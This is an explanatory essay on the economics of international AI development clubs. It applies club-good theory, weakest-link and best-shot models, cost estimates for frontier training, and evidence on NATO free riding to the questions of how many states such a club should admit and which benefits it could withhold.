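# Membership, Exclusion and Free Riding in International AI Development Clubs

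## What an AI development club would produce, and which benefits it could withhold

An AI development club is a group of states that jointly funds advanced AI and reserves some of the benefits for its members. No such club yet builds frontier models, which are those at or near the best capability available at the time. Developers in the United States and China do, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats those two countries as the only ones where frontier models are built. Everyone else buys access or uses free models that trail the best. The obvious candidates for such a club are the middle powers, states other than the US and China with substantial AI talent, money or supply-chain assets, though several proposals put the US at the centre.

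How many states should join an AI development club, and on what terms, depends on what members would get that outsiders would not, because the club can require contributions only in return for benefits it can withhold.

### Proposals and existing coalitions

The proposals differ mostly over who leads. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI, in which the United States and allies such as the UK, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia would jointly invest in a cluster of chips for training state-of-the-art models. The Intelsat for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work) proposal is modeled on the international consortium that built the first global satellite network. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), one of the proposals listed in *International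 Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would give one international body the exclusive right to build the most advanced systems. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a club without either superpower, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool large training runs and computing infrastructure, and each contributor would receive matching rights to use the results.

No coalition that exists in early December 2026 jointly trains frontier models. Pax Silica, a US-led group with 24 signatories, works on AI supply chains, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 founding members. In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to safeguard AI technologies and supply networks against risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. The *Paris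 Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on Government.nl, is a diplomatic statement from the same month about managing the risks of frontier models.

The nearest thing to an exception is a planned European lab. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that European countries have agreed to set up a joint lab for frontier AI, the European Future AI Lab, with more than €1 billion in initial funding and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027. According to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), seven countries including France would pool 100 million GPU hours a year (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models), and the lab would be open and non-profit. It would be a joint project, but if it gives its results to everybody, it would reserve little for its members.

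### Rivalry, exclusion and free riding

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep non-payers from using it. A sandwich is both, so it is a private good. A swimming pool with a gate is a club good because the owner can turn away anyone without a ticket, and one more swimmer takes nothing from the others until the lanes fill up. After that, each additional swimmer makes the pool worse for the others, and economists call this loss a crowding cost.

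A public good is neither rival nor excludable. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the example of star-gazing. One person's enjoyment of a meteor shower takes nothing from a neighbour's, and if the town dims its street lamps, everyone sees more, including those who opposed the expense. Fish in the open sea are rival but not excludable. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives examples among states, with satellite networks as a club good and a stable climate as a public good.

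Free riding means benefiting from what others pay for while paying nothing, or less than one's share. A national government can tax free riders, but as Barrett points out, no world government can tax states, so anything states supply together they supply voluntarily. Excluding states that don't pay is the nearest substitute for a tax. This is why *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville 2021), which summarizes a paper de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum, finds that individual and group interests are easiest to align over goods that are excludable and non-rival, where the users have paid and their use does not reduce the supply.

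Whether outsiders can be excluded from a good often depends on policy. Any boat can fish in unregulated coastal waters, but a government can keep boats out by issuing licences and sending patrols. Barrett observes that a group of states might be able to patrol the high seas, but that international law does not permit them to exclude others. Much of what an AI club would produce resembles the coastal fishery, because members could exclude outsiders for as long as they were willing to pay to guard it.

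### Why AI invites pooling

Training a frontier model is one large cost, paid before anyone uses the model. Running the model costs chip time and electricity for every answer. Let F be the cost of training, c the cost of one unit of use, and q the amount a member uses. If n states split the training cost equally, each pays F/n + cq. If F is $10 billion, a state on its own pays all of it, each of five members pays $2 billion, and each of ten pays $1 billion. Pooling therefore lowers each member's training cost but not its cost of use, cq, apart from any discount on bulk purchases.

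Barrett gives a condition for when states need a club to cover F. Suppose an all-or-nothing good costs C, and let B₁ be the benefit to the country that gains most from it. If B₁ is greater than C, that country will probably supply the good alone, as the United States did with polio vaccines. If C is greater than B₁ but smaller than the combined benefits to all countries, no state will supply the good alone, although all of them would be better off with it. Barrett's examples of this second case are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the fusion reactor project ITER. The United States is plainly in the first case, since its companies already build frontier models without money from foreign governments. The middle powers may be in the second.

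The value of a club's benefits depends on what a state could get without joining. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese models with openly published weights cost very little to obtain, which weakens the case for paying to reproduce another general-purpose model. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and the cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". This gap limits what a club can withhold. If the premium is small, exclusion is a weak threat because an outsider can download something almost as good, but if it is large, membership could be worth a great deal.

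### Sorting the club's outputs

A club would produce several kinds of output, including model weights and evaluations. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves.

| Output | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Until somebody steals or publishes them | Club good that can turn public overnight |
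| Paid access to a model | Only when chips are scarce | Yes, with some leakage | Club good, with crowding |
| Computing time | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Trade secrets about training | No | While those who know them keep quiet | Club good that wears away |
| Safety research | No | For a while | Mostly a public good |
| Evaluation results | No | Yes, if the testers keep them confidential | Club or public good, as the club chooses |
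| Lower risk of catastrophe | No | No | Public good |

Model weights are the hardest benefit to withhold. Copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact, so a club could supply a twentieth member as easily as a second. The same ease of copying means that a single theft permanently ends the club's ability to exclude outsiders, since nobody can recall a copy. If every member keeps the weights on its own machines, a thief needs to breach only the least secure machine. A club can avoid this by holding the weights in one place and selling or allotting access to them, but members must then trust whoever runs that place.

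Access to an AI model is an excludable benefit, and a government can have it withdrawn at short notice. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic extended its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, according to Winter-Levy and colleagues, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Brookings, so it suspended the models for everybody, including Americans. Washington later lifted the restriction. A club would need to know who its users were to exclude non-members without also cutting off its own members.

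Paying customers can also copy some of a model's capabilities without having its weights. They do this through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. It is uncertain how much of a developer's lead survives this. In the scenario where Winter-Levy and colleagues see the frontier premium staying large, the leading companies learn to block distillation and keep their methods and data secret.

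Computing time is a rival good, because an hour on a chip that one member uses is an hour that no other member can have. When chips are short, access to the model becomes rival too, even if the weights are not. The planned European lab would have 100 million GPU hours a year, equivalent to roughly 11,400 chips running day and night. An equal split among seven countries would give each about 14.3 million hours, and an eighth country would cut that to 12.5 million. A club of middle powers could also lose access to chips that another country controls. Japan's Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, which, as Brookings notes, leaves it within reach of US jurisdiction.

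Trade secrets, such as how to prepare training data or keep a long run stable, are non-rival and easy enough to withhold at first. A club's hold on them weakens as staff change jobs and competitors work out the same techniques. Safety research usually spreads faster. Blomquist and colleagues observe that its inputs (chips, funding, specialists) are rival and excludable, but the resulting knowledge often is not. Intellectual property law can restrict that knowledge for a time, but it tends to shape practice across the field eventually. They also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which better tools for seeing inside a model may help people oversee it and also help them build riskier applications. That alone would make some safety results worth withholding.

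Evaluation results are easier to classify because the club that runs a test can decide which governments see the results. A finding that a model can help plan a cyberattack is just as accurate when more governments read it.

The remaining benefit is a lower risk of global catastrophe, which no treaty could reserve for members. Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies underinvest in safety because the developer bears the cost of safety measures while everyone shares the benefit. Member states would be tempted to underinvest for the same reason. A club that offered only safety would have no way to make anyone pay for it. Clubs would therefore have to fund safety work through the benefits they can withhold.

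In one respect, the table makes the club look better than it is. It counts weights and secrets as non-rival because a second user does not use them up. But competing states may care less about having a capability than about having it first, in which case each additional holder reduces the value of what the others have. Economists' definitions of rivalry do not cover this loss, but a member would certainly consider it when deciding whether to admit a rival.

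### How contributions combine

How hard a public benefit is to supply depends partly on how individual contributions combine. Economists long assumed that they sum. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out two other rules, under which the amount everyone enjoys equals either the smallest individual contribution or the largest. Barrett applied all three rules to relations between states, and his later book *Why Cooperate?* calls them aggregate effort, weakest link and single best effort.

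Suppose three developers put 9, 8 and 2 units of effort into a common good. The world gets 19 units of the good if the amount depends on the sum of their efforts, 9 if it depends on the single best effort, and 2 if it depends on the weakest link. If the developer contributing the most adds three units of effort, the sum rises to 22 and the best effort to 12, but the weakest link stays at 2.

Cutting greenhouse gases depends on countries' combined efforts, since a tonne counts the same wherever it comes from. Diverting an asteroid takes a single best effort; Jonathan Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, adds satellite navigation, which one country built and the world uses. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because one country that still harbours it can reinfect the rest. Barrett cites estimates that eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million more than controlling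 it and has saved the world some $1.35 billion a year. Yet voluntary contributions were meagre, and the campaign nearly failed.

An AI breakthrough, like deflecting an asteroid, is a best-shot good. One developer, or one club acting as a single developer, is enough to produce it, and further contributors matter only if the first cannot afford the attempt. AI Impacts (2016) put the technical problem of making very advanced AI safe in the same class, and expected some government to make a substantial attempt at it, provided states were not racing one another. That seems right about discovering a safety method, but developers may not use the method once it exists. A technique for keeping a model under control protects nobody from a developer who skips it to save time, so the least careful developer may set the level of safety for all. Blomquist and colleagues similarly treat research advances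 as best-shot goods and basic safeguards in every jurisdiction as weakest-link goods.

The weakest-link rule holds strictly only if one careless developer can harm everyone, whatever the others do. Anomaly points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter for the climate. A developer far behind the frontier may similarly be too weak to matter, and good defences elsewhere could reduce the damage from a stronger one. So the rule applies mainly to developers whose models are powerful enough to do serious harm abroad. There would be more of these developers if model weights were stolen or published.

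Experiments give some grounds for optimism. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free riding would be greatest under the best shot, where people can leave the work to whoever does most, and least under the weakest link, where shirkers also reduce their own benefit. Their subjects behaved as predicted. But the result applies to AI only if the private gain from carelessness does not outweigh that loss. Barrett makes the same distinction for disease. If the last infected country gains by eliminating the disease once all the others have done so, coordination is enough, as it was for smallpox. If it does not gain, the countries face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each does better by shirking although all would be better off if none did. A developer who skips a month of safety tests may gain a month on every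 competitor, which looks much more like the dilemma. A club can forbid its members to do this, but it can only bargain with outsiders, using the weights, access and computing time it is able to withhold.

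## How many members a club should have

Each new member lowers the others' share of the training bill but also gets in their way, and at some point the added crowding outweighs the savings. If nothing but the members' shares changed as the club grew, the best club would include every state willing to pay.

### Buchanan's theory

The economist James Buchanan set out this trade-off in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). Economic theory at the time dealt mainly with purely private and purely public goods. Buchanan wanted a theory of the goods in between, and he began with everyday cases, such as swimming pools, which are private in rich communities and shared in poorer ones. Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) quotes his remark that "few, if any, goods satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness". People often call roads and libraries public goods, for example, but even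 these get crowded.

Buchanan assumed that members are identical, that they split the cost equally and that excluding outsiders costs nothing. The saving from one more member shrinks quickly as the club grows. Going from two members to three cuts each member's share by 1/6 of the total bill, but going from twenty to twenty-one cuts it by only 1/420 of the bill. The club should stop growing when the saving from one more member no longer outweighs the crowding that member adds.

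Members also have to decide how much to build, which both affects and depends on how many members they admit. A bigger swimming pool costs more, so it helps to have more people to share the cost, and it can hold more swimmers before it gets crowded. Similarly, an AI club that doubled its stock of chips could admit more states before computing time ran short.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. They are in billions of dollars, and it is easiest to read them as yearly amounts. Suppose that membership is worth b to each state, that training costs F in total, and that each state in the club imposes a crowding cost of c on every member. (In the earlier formula for the cost of AI, c stood for the cost of using a model. Here it stands for crowding.) With n members, the net benefit to each is

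b − F/n − cn.

Let b = 6, F = 20 and c = 0.2.

| Members | Share of the bill | Crowding cost | Net benefit to each | Total for all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 11 | 1.82 | 2.2 | 1.98 | 21.8 |
| 15 | 1.33 | 3.0 | 1.67 | 25.0 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 20.0 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 6.0 | −0.67 | −20.0 |

The club is worth having at any size from four members to 26. One more member saves each of the others about F/n² and costs each of them c. The best size for each member is where the two are equal, at n = √(F/c), which here is √100, or 10.

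The total net benefit is largest at a different size. Multiplying the net benefit per member by n gives bn − F − cn², where the bill F is constant because the club pays it once whatever its size. A newcomer adds b to the total and subtracts about 2cn, half from the crowding the newcomer suffers and half from the crowding the newcomer causes. The total therefore peaks at n = b/(2c), which is 15.

Admitting an eleventh state would cut each insider's share of the bill by $182 million but add $200 million of crowding, so each of the ten would lose $18 million. Insiders who consider only their own gains and losses will reject the applicant to save about $180 million between them, even though it would gain $1.98 billion by joining. In this sense, they stop admitting members too early.

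The same thing happens with other numbers. At the size its members prefer, √(F/c), the club gives each of them b − 2√(Fc). Whenever that is more than zero, √(F/c) is smaller than b/(2c), the size at which the total peaks. Any club of this kind that is worth joining therefore stops growing before it reaches that size.

Buchanan might not have accepted the total as a target. According to *Retrospectives*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he devised the theory of clubs to support a form of welfare economics that had no social welfare function, which is a formula for adding up everybody's well-being. He wanted each person to pay exactly what they were willing to pay. Adding up dollars requires fewer assumptions than adding up well-being, but it still assumes that a billion dollars is worth the same to Portugal as to Germany.

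Even on the dollar measure, insiders have no reason to stop admitting members early if they can charge for entry. The ten founders could admit five more states, charge each of them up to $1.67 billion, and end up with as much as $2.5 billion apiece instead of $2 billion. To set the fee, the founders would need to know what membership was worth to each applicant, and applicants would have reason to understate it.

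The conclusion also fails if the states left outside can form equally good clubs of their own. Thirty states would gain $60 billion in total in three clubs of ten, compared with $50 billion in two clubs of fifteen. It is reasonable to assume that outsiders can form equally good clubs for swimming pools, but a second AI club would have to pay F again and find another set of chips and researchers, and it would add another developer to the race.

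The gap between the members' preferred size and the size that maximises the total closes as training gets more expensive. If F rose from 20 to 45, the preferred size would rise from 10 to 15 and the two would be equal, but the club would then only break even.

### Members who differ

Real states differ in how much AI they would use and what they want from it. *Club theory* (Sandler and Tschirhart, 1997) surveys three decades of work, in which economists extended the theory to clubs whose members differ, to the costs of running a club, and to members who know things about themselves that the others do not.

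When members want to use a shared resource by different amounts, the standard solution is a toll. Everyone pays the same price per hour, set to cover the crowding that an hour of use causes, so heavy users pay more in total. A flat membership fee works worse because extra hours are then free and members use too much. Tolls would suit computing time, which is easy to meter, but would do little for secrecy, where the harm depends on how careful a member is.

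The effect of a new member can depend on who it is. A slow golfer holds up a course more than a quick one, and a learned society might pay a famous scholar to join. An AI club might likewise pay a state with a chip industry to join, while a state whose ministries leak secrets could do too much harm to be worth admitting, even if it paid its full share.

In Buchanan's model, members crowd each other even if they agree about everything. Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, in *International Unions* (2005), model the opposite case, in which states do not crowd each other but disagree about policy. Each state benefits from its own public spending and from a fraction β of every other member's spending. If all N members spend the same amount g, each enjoys g[1 + β(N − 1)]. With β at 0.1 and eleven members, each state gets two dollars' worth of the good for every dollar it spends. In return, members must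 accept a common policy, which they set by majority vote and which therefore follows the median member's wishes.

A union of this kind ends up with states whose preferences are close together. It is also too small, because states far from the median stay out and the union loses their spending. Existing members accept a single newcomer only if it would move the median very little. Two candidates from opposite sides of the median can both get in, because together they leave it about where it was. A unanimity rule makes admission harder, because the member whose preferences are furthest from the candidate's can then veto it.

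Alesina and colleagues also find that a union is at least as large, and can be larger, when its members commit in advance to a short list of joint policies, and that a majority prefers this arrangement. When members instead decide case by case what to centralise, the median member extends the union's powers too far, and states that foresee this stay out. This suggests that the members of an AI club could agree to train a model jointly but leave each member to decide how to regulate it, sell it and use it in its own armed forces.

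States could go further and give up the idea of one best size. *Federalism and clubs* (1992) considers a system of "functional federalism", in which governments make separate agreements with different partners for each purpose. A few states might hold the model weights, while a larger group bought access and a still larger one compared test results. The most sensitive task would then not limit membership for the others. This arrangement would require a good deal of negotiation, and the inner group would have to be willing to let others into the outer ones.

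### How an AI club gets crowded

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for a club of middle powers. It calls these states "bridge powers" and argues that a partnership of them could build frontier models. It also suggests where the crowding would come from.

Chips are the most familiar case of crowding, but how much a new member adds to it depends on what members use the chips for. If each state runs the model on its own chips, a new member brings its own capacity and crowds nobody. But it would add to the competition for shared chips, since researchers from every member would want them for experiments. A state that runs the model at home also needs its own copy of the weights, so relieving the chip shortage this way would make the weights easier to steal.

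Slow decisions may do more harm than they would in other joint projects, because frontier AI keeps advancing while members negotiate. Abecassis and colleagues warn that lengthy searches for consensus hampered some earlier multinational projects, and would give appointed managers freedom to run the partnership under the states' oversight. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a budget that would pay for a leading run when negotiations begin would cover less than two-thirds of one six months later. Under a unanimity rule, members must wait for the slowest government, and a group of ten is more likely than a group of five to include a very slow one, though it will not necessarily take longer.

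Members would also disagree over the model's values. Abecassis and colleagues complain that American and Chinese developers build their own values into their models through their choice of training data and of which behaviour to reward. A joint model would have values built into it in the same way. A member that lost a vote on, for example, what the model says about religion or whether it helps with weapons research would be in much the same position as a customer of an American company, except that it would also have paid for the training.

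Sharing only part of the work would reduce this problem. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could pool pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from large amounts of data, and use the result for many purposes. Companies in each country could then do the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. This resembles the short list of joint policies that lets a union have more members. But companies that retrain a model usually need its weights, unless they do the work on the club's own machines. Sharing the weights would again mean giving up secrecy to admit more members.

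As a rough estimate of the risk to secrecy, suppose each member independently has a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. In a club of n members, the chance that nobody leaks them that year is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82% for ten members and 55% for thirty. Ten members would also have about a 55% chance of keeping the weights secret for three years.

Leaks would probably not be independent. Members might use the same security software or hire the same contractors, and one foreign intelligence service might attack them all, so a single flaw could expose several members at once. For the same 2% annual risk per member, such clustering would make a year without any leaks more likely. If all members leak together or not at all, the chance of a year without a leak is 98% at any club size. If no two members ever leak in the same year, the chance is 1 − 0.02n, which is 80% for ten members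 and 40% for thirty. Assuming independence gives an estimate near the pessimistic end of this range.

Assuming a constant 2% chance of a leak per member is probably too optimistic. Each member's precautions protect all the others, so members of a larger club have less reason to take them. Founders are also likely to choose their most trustworthy partners first. If the first ten members each have a 2% chance of leaking and the next twenty each have a 4% chance, the chance that all thirty keep the secret is only 36%. If the weights were held at one site, the number of members would matter less than the number of people with access.

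A leak of research results could also be costly, even if no model weights leaked. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs behind released models took about 10% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The shares were 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Most of the rest pays for finding out what works, including experiments that fail. A rival that learned the results could skip much of this spending, so a member's engineer who disclosed them might cost the club more than the price of a training run. There is little evidence that followers save this much. If they did, final runs should take a larger share of their spending. This is true of MiniMax, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

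### What F might be

Abecassis and colleagues projected the costs of the leading training run and the leading computing cluster for each year from 2025 to 2028. For the training run, they started from an estimated $480 million for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and multiplied by 2.4 a year. For the cluster, they started from $3 billion for the hardware behind Grok 3 and multiplied by 1.9 a year. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) tracks the growth of a real data centre in Memphis, partly by satellite, which allows a check on the cluster projection.

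| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run, projected | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading cluster, hardware only, projected | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |
| Colossus 2, whole site, Epoch AI's estimate | 9.1 (October) | 35.8 (June) | 58.0 (February, forecast) | – |

The cluster projection was too low from the start. Colossus 2 had already cost an estimated $9.1 billion in October 2025, a month before the plan came out. Epoch AI's figures include buildings and power equipment, so they are not directly comparable with the projection. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers account for 60% of the cost of owning a typical one-gigawatt data centre. If servers made up the same share of Colossus 2's capital cost, they had cost about $21 billion by June 2026, nearly four times the projection for 2026 and slightly more than the projection for 2028.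 Three developers share the site, but even a third of its servers would have cost more than $5.7 billion.

Colossus 2 is not an outlier. A site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle had overtaken it by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, due for completion in 2028, should be more than twice as large as either is now, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts its eventual cost at more than $100 billion. Epoch's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and an error of that size would not be enough to make the projection correct.

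It is less clear whether the projection for training runs held. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch's database up to July 2026, shows the most expensive run still costing hundreds of millions of dollars, below the projected $1.1 billion. But the database has cost estimates for only some models, so it could be missing a more expensive run. Abecassis and colleagues also cited a much higher forecast from Anthropic's chief executive, of $5 billion to $10 billion for a run by 2026.

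A club would have to pay for much more than one training run. If final runs take between 10% and 23% of spending on research computing, as they did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, a $1.1 billion run implies a yearly computing bill of roughly $5 billion to $11 billion. The club would also have to pay research staff, whose cost is not included in the projections. Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4.

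Developers' spending points to a higher figure. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to reporting that Epoch AI compiled. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure alone, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Much of that goes to serving customers. If two-fifths goes to training, roughly as in 2025, then F for a developer like Anthropic is about $16 billion a year, not far from the invented $20 billion. Matching OpenAI would cost more, since it committed to about $50 billion in computing spending in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

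A club could aim lower and build a typical one-gigawatt data centre, about the size of Colossus 2 today, which costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over the life of the equipment, that is about $8.5 billion a year on Epoch AI's cost model, or $850 million for each of ten members. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a club need not match American spending, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less. But a cheaper model further behind the frontier would also be worth less to members, so b would fall along with F.

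The preferred size of the club is not very sensitive to these figures because the formula takes a square root, so training costs must quadruple before each member wants twice as many partners. With F at 16 and the other figures as before, the preferred size is nine. The evidence on c is much weaker. Doubling c lowers the preferred size to about six, and halving it raises the size to about thirteen. If F grew to 64 and the benefit stayed at 6, members would want eighteen partners, but each member would lose money. Rising training costs are therefore a reason to admit more states only if the value of a frontier model also rises.

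### What candidates would bring

Dividing F by the number of members assumes that each new member contributes a full share. In practice, a few states hold most of the useful resources.

According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, China 15% and the EU 5%. They also counted the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and only 79,000 in the rest of the G7. These counts must be far too low, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million. The shares are better supported, because Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, including many that would not join.

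Planned European sites would help. Abecassis and colleagues expected five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, in addition to the German supercomputer Jupiter, which has 24,000. If all five opened on time and did nothing else, together they would roughly match Colossus 2, one of the largest American sites, which held about 440,000 chips in June 2026. Splitting training across five places would make it somewhat less efficient, and most of the chips would come from American companies. Adding members would not change where the chips came from unless one of the new members could make advanced chips itself.

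Electricity is a looser constraint. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that 30 gigawatts would take about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of the UK's. One gigawatt would take about 3% of the UK's capacity and less than 1% of Japan's. One large member could power a site like Colossus 2, so a club would need several host countries only if it wanted to build on the scale of the whole American AI industry.

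Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous, since it would include a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California or a British one who works for an American company in London. The figure is an upper limit on how many of these researchers a club might attract, and the plan relies on "calling home" many of them with high salaries and an inspiring project.

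The proposal also relies on bringing researchers together. Abecassis and colleagues think that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite ample chips and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. They want a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, so most members would send their best people to work in another member's country. A state that expected its own laboratory in return for its money would have to settle for access to the model, and a larger club would leave more states in that position.

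## Free riding by members: what military alliances show

A member of an AI club may pay less than its share if it expects its partners to fund the project anyway. Military alliances offer the longest record of what states do in this position. NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states, publishes figures on its members' defence spending going back to 1949, and researchers have argued over them since the 1960s.

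### Why the largest ally pays more than its share

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) treated deterrence as a public good among allies. An army strong enough to deter an attack on the alliance protects every member, whoever paid for it. Each government sets its own budget, taking its allies' budgets as given.

Suppose an ally values total defence, Q, at v ln Q and pays 1 for each unit it provides. One more unit is worth v/Q, which falls as Q grows, so the ally buys units until Q reaches v. On its own, a large ally with v = 10 would buy 10 units, and a small ally with v = 4 would buy 4.

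If the two form an alliance and keep spending as before, they have 14 units between them. One more unit is then worth about 0.71 to the large ally and 0.29 to the small one, but still costs 1, so both cut back. The small ally never wants more than 4 units in total. Since its partner provides more than that, it stops spending, and the large ally settles at 10. The small ally now gets 10 units without paying for any, while the large ally is no better off than it was alone.

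The alliance also ends up with too little defence, because each ally counts only its own benefit when it decides whether to buy another unit. One more unit is worth 14/Q to the two allies together, so they would do best with 14 units, but they have only 10.

The small ally pays nothing only because the example is so simple. Olson and Zeckhauser note that free protection makes a country richer in effect, and it may spend part of the gain on defence. Each addition to defence may also cost more than the last. Chen and Zeckhauser (2016), in *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World*, work through a case of this kind, in which a country four times the size of its partner contributes sixteen times as much. They call the smaller country's behaviour cheap riding, which means paying something but too little. Olson and Zeckhauser expected an exception in all-out war, when a country may not cut its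 own effort however much its allies do. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew.

The two allies could agree to buy 14 units and split the cost 10 to 4, in proportion to their benefits. But the small ally would refuse, because its net benefit would be 6.6 (4 ln 14 − 4), compared with 9.2 when it rides free. The large ally could threaten to cut its own forces, but Olson and Zeckhauser argue that such threats are weak because the large ally has the most to lose from carrying them out.

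Chen and Zeckhauser propose a more modest bargain, in which each ally pays what it would have paid anyway and the two share only the cost of the extra units. In the example, the large ally would pay for its original 10 units plus 2.86 of the additional 4, and the small ally would pay for 1.14. Both gain, and the alliance reaches 14 units, although the small ally pays only 8% of the total.

### The NATO correlations and the joint-product reply

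If the theory is right, larger allies should spend a larger share of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on 14 NATO members in 1964. They ranked the countries by gross national product (GNP) and by the share of it that went to defence, and found a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship. The United States spent 9.0% of its GNP and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal, which was fighting an independence movement in Angola at the time, was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy in the sample but spent the second-largest share, 7.7%.

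The pattern soon faded. Sandler and Forbes (1980) put the correlation at 0.319 for 1960 and 0.099 for 1975, and found that it was no longer statistically significant after 1967, according to a review of later work in *Free-Riding in Alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2015). Olson and Zeckhauser's figure for 1960 was 0.635, so the result was sensitive to data and method even before it weakened, which is not surprising with only 14 countries.

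Sandler and his co-authors explained the change with a joint-product model, in which military spending can both deter attacks on the whole alliance and bring benefits that only the spender enjoys. Nuclear missiles mostly deter, while troops and air defences also limit the damage to the country that has them if deterrence fails. In 1967 NATO adopted flexible response, under which it might meet an attack with conventional forces first. Small allies could then be less sure that others would defend them in full, so they had more reason to pay for their own forces.

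Suppose the small ally in the earlier example also gets a private benefit worth 1.2 ln q from the q units it provides itself. The large ally still tops up the total to 10, so one more unit is worth 4/10 to the small ally from the shared deterrence plus 1.2/q from the private benefit. The sum equals the cost of 1 when q is 2. The small ally therefore provides 2 units instead of none, and the large ally provides the other 8. The total does not change, because the large ally cuts one unit for each unit the small ally adds. It would rise if the large ally also had private reasons to spend.

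Olson and Zeckhauser had already noted that private quarrels make allies keep larger forces, and warned that the United States might find too much unity among its allies "extremely expensive".

Plümper and Neumayer doubt that the type of weapon matters so much. Air defences that protect Chicago may make an American promise to fight for Denmark more believable, since America would suffer less harm by keeping it. They think the incentive to free ride depends mainly on how closely the allies' interests match, because small allies can rely on a large one that would defend them in its own interest.

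### Later tests

Plümper and Neumayer argue that comparing spending shares has a more basic flaw, because the shares also depend on how wide a country's interests are. The United States keeps troops in about 150 countries and would spend a larger share of its income on defence than Denmark even if NATO did not exist. They therefore looked at growth in spending, which depends less on the breadth of those interests.

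Their sample was 12 NATO allies between 1956 and 1988. For each ally, they estimated how much its military spending rose when American spending rose, and when Soviet spending grew faster than American. They added the two responses and called an ally a free rider if the sum was less than 1. By this definition, every ally except Portugal was a free rider, though the result for West Germany did not hold in all their checks. West Germany's responses summed to about 0.63, Norway's to 0.51 and Britain's to −0.36.

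The correlation between an ally's free riding and the size of its economy, measured by gross domestic product (GDP), was 0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Geography mattered more. With Portugal excluded, allies that bordered a Soviet-bloc country, or lay within 150 miles of one by sea, free rode noticeably less than other allies.

This test also has a problem because it measures whether allies reacted to the superpowers, not how much they contributed. An ally that steadily took on more of the burden would count as a free rider if its spending didn't respond to the superpowers' spending. In Plümper and Neumayer's data, the allies' spending grew by an average of 3.3% a year, compared with 1.7% for the United States.

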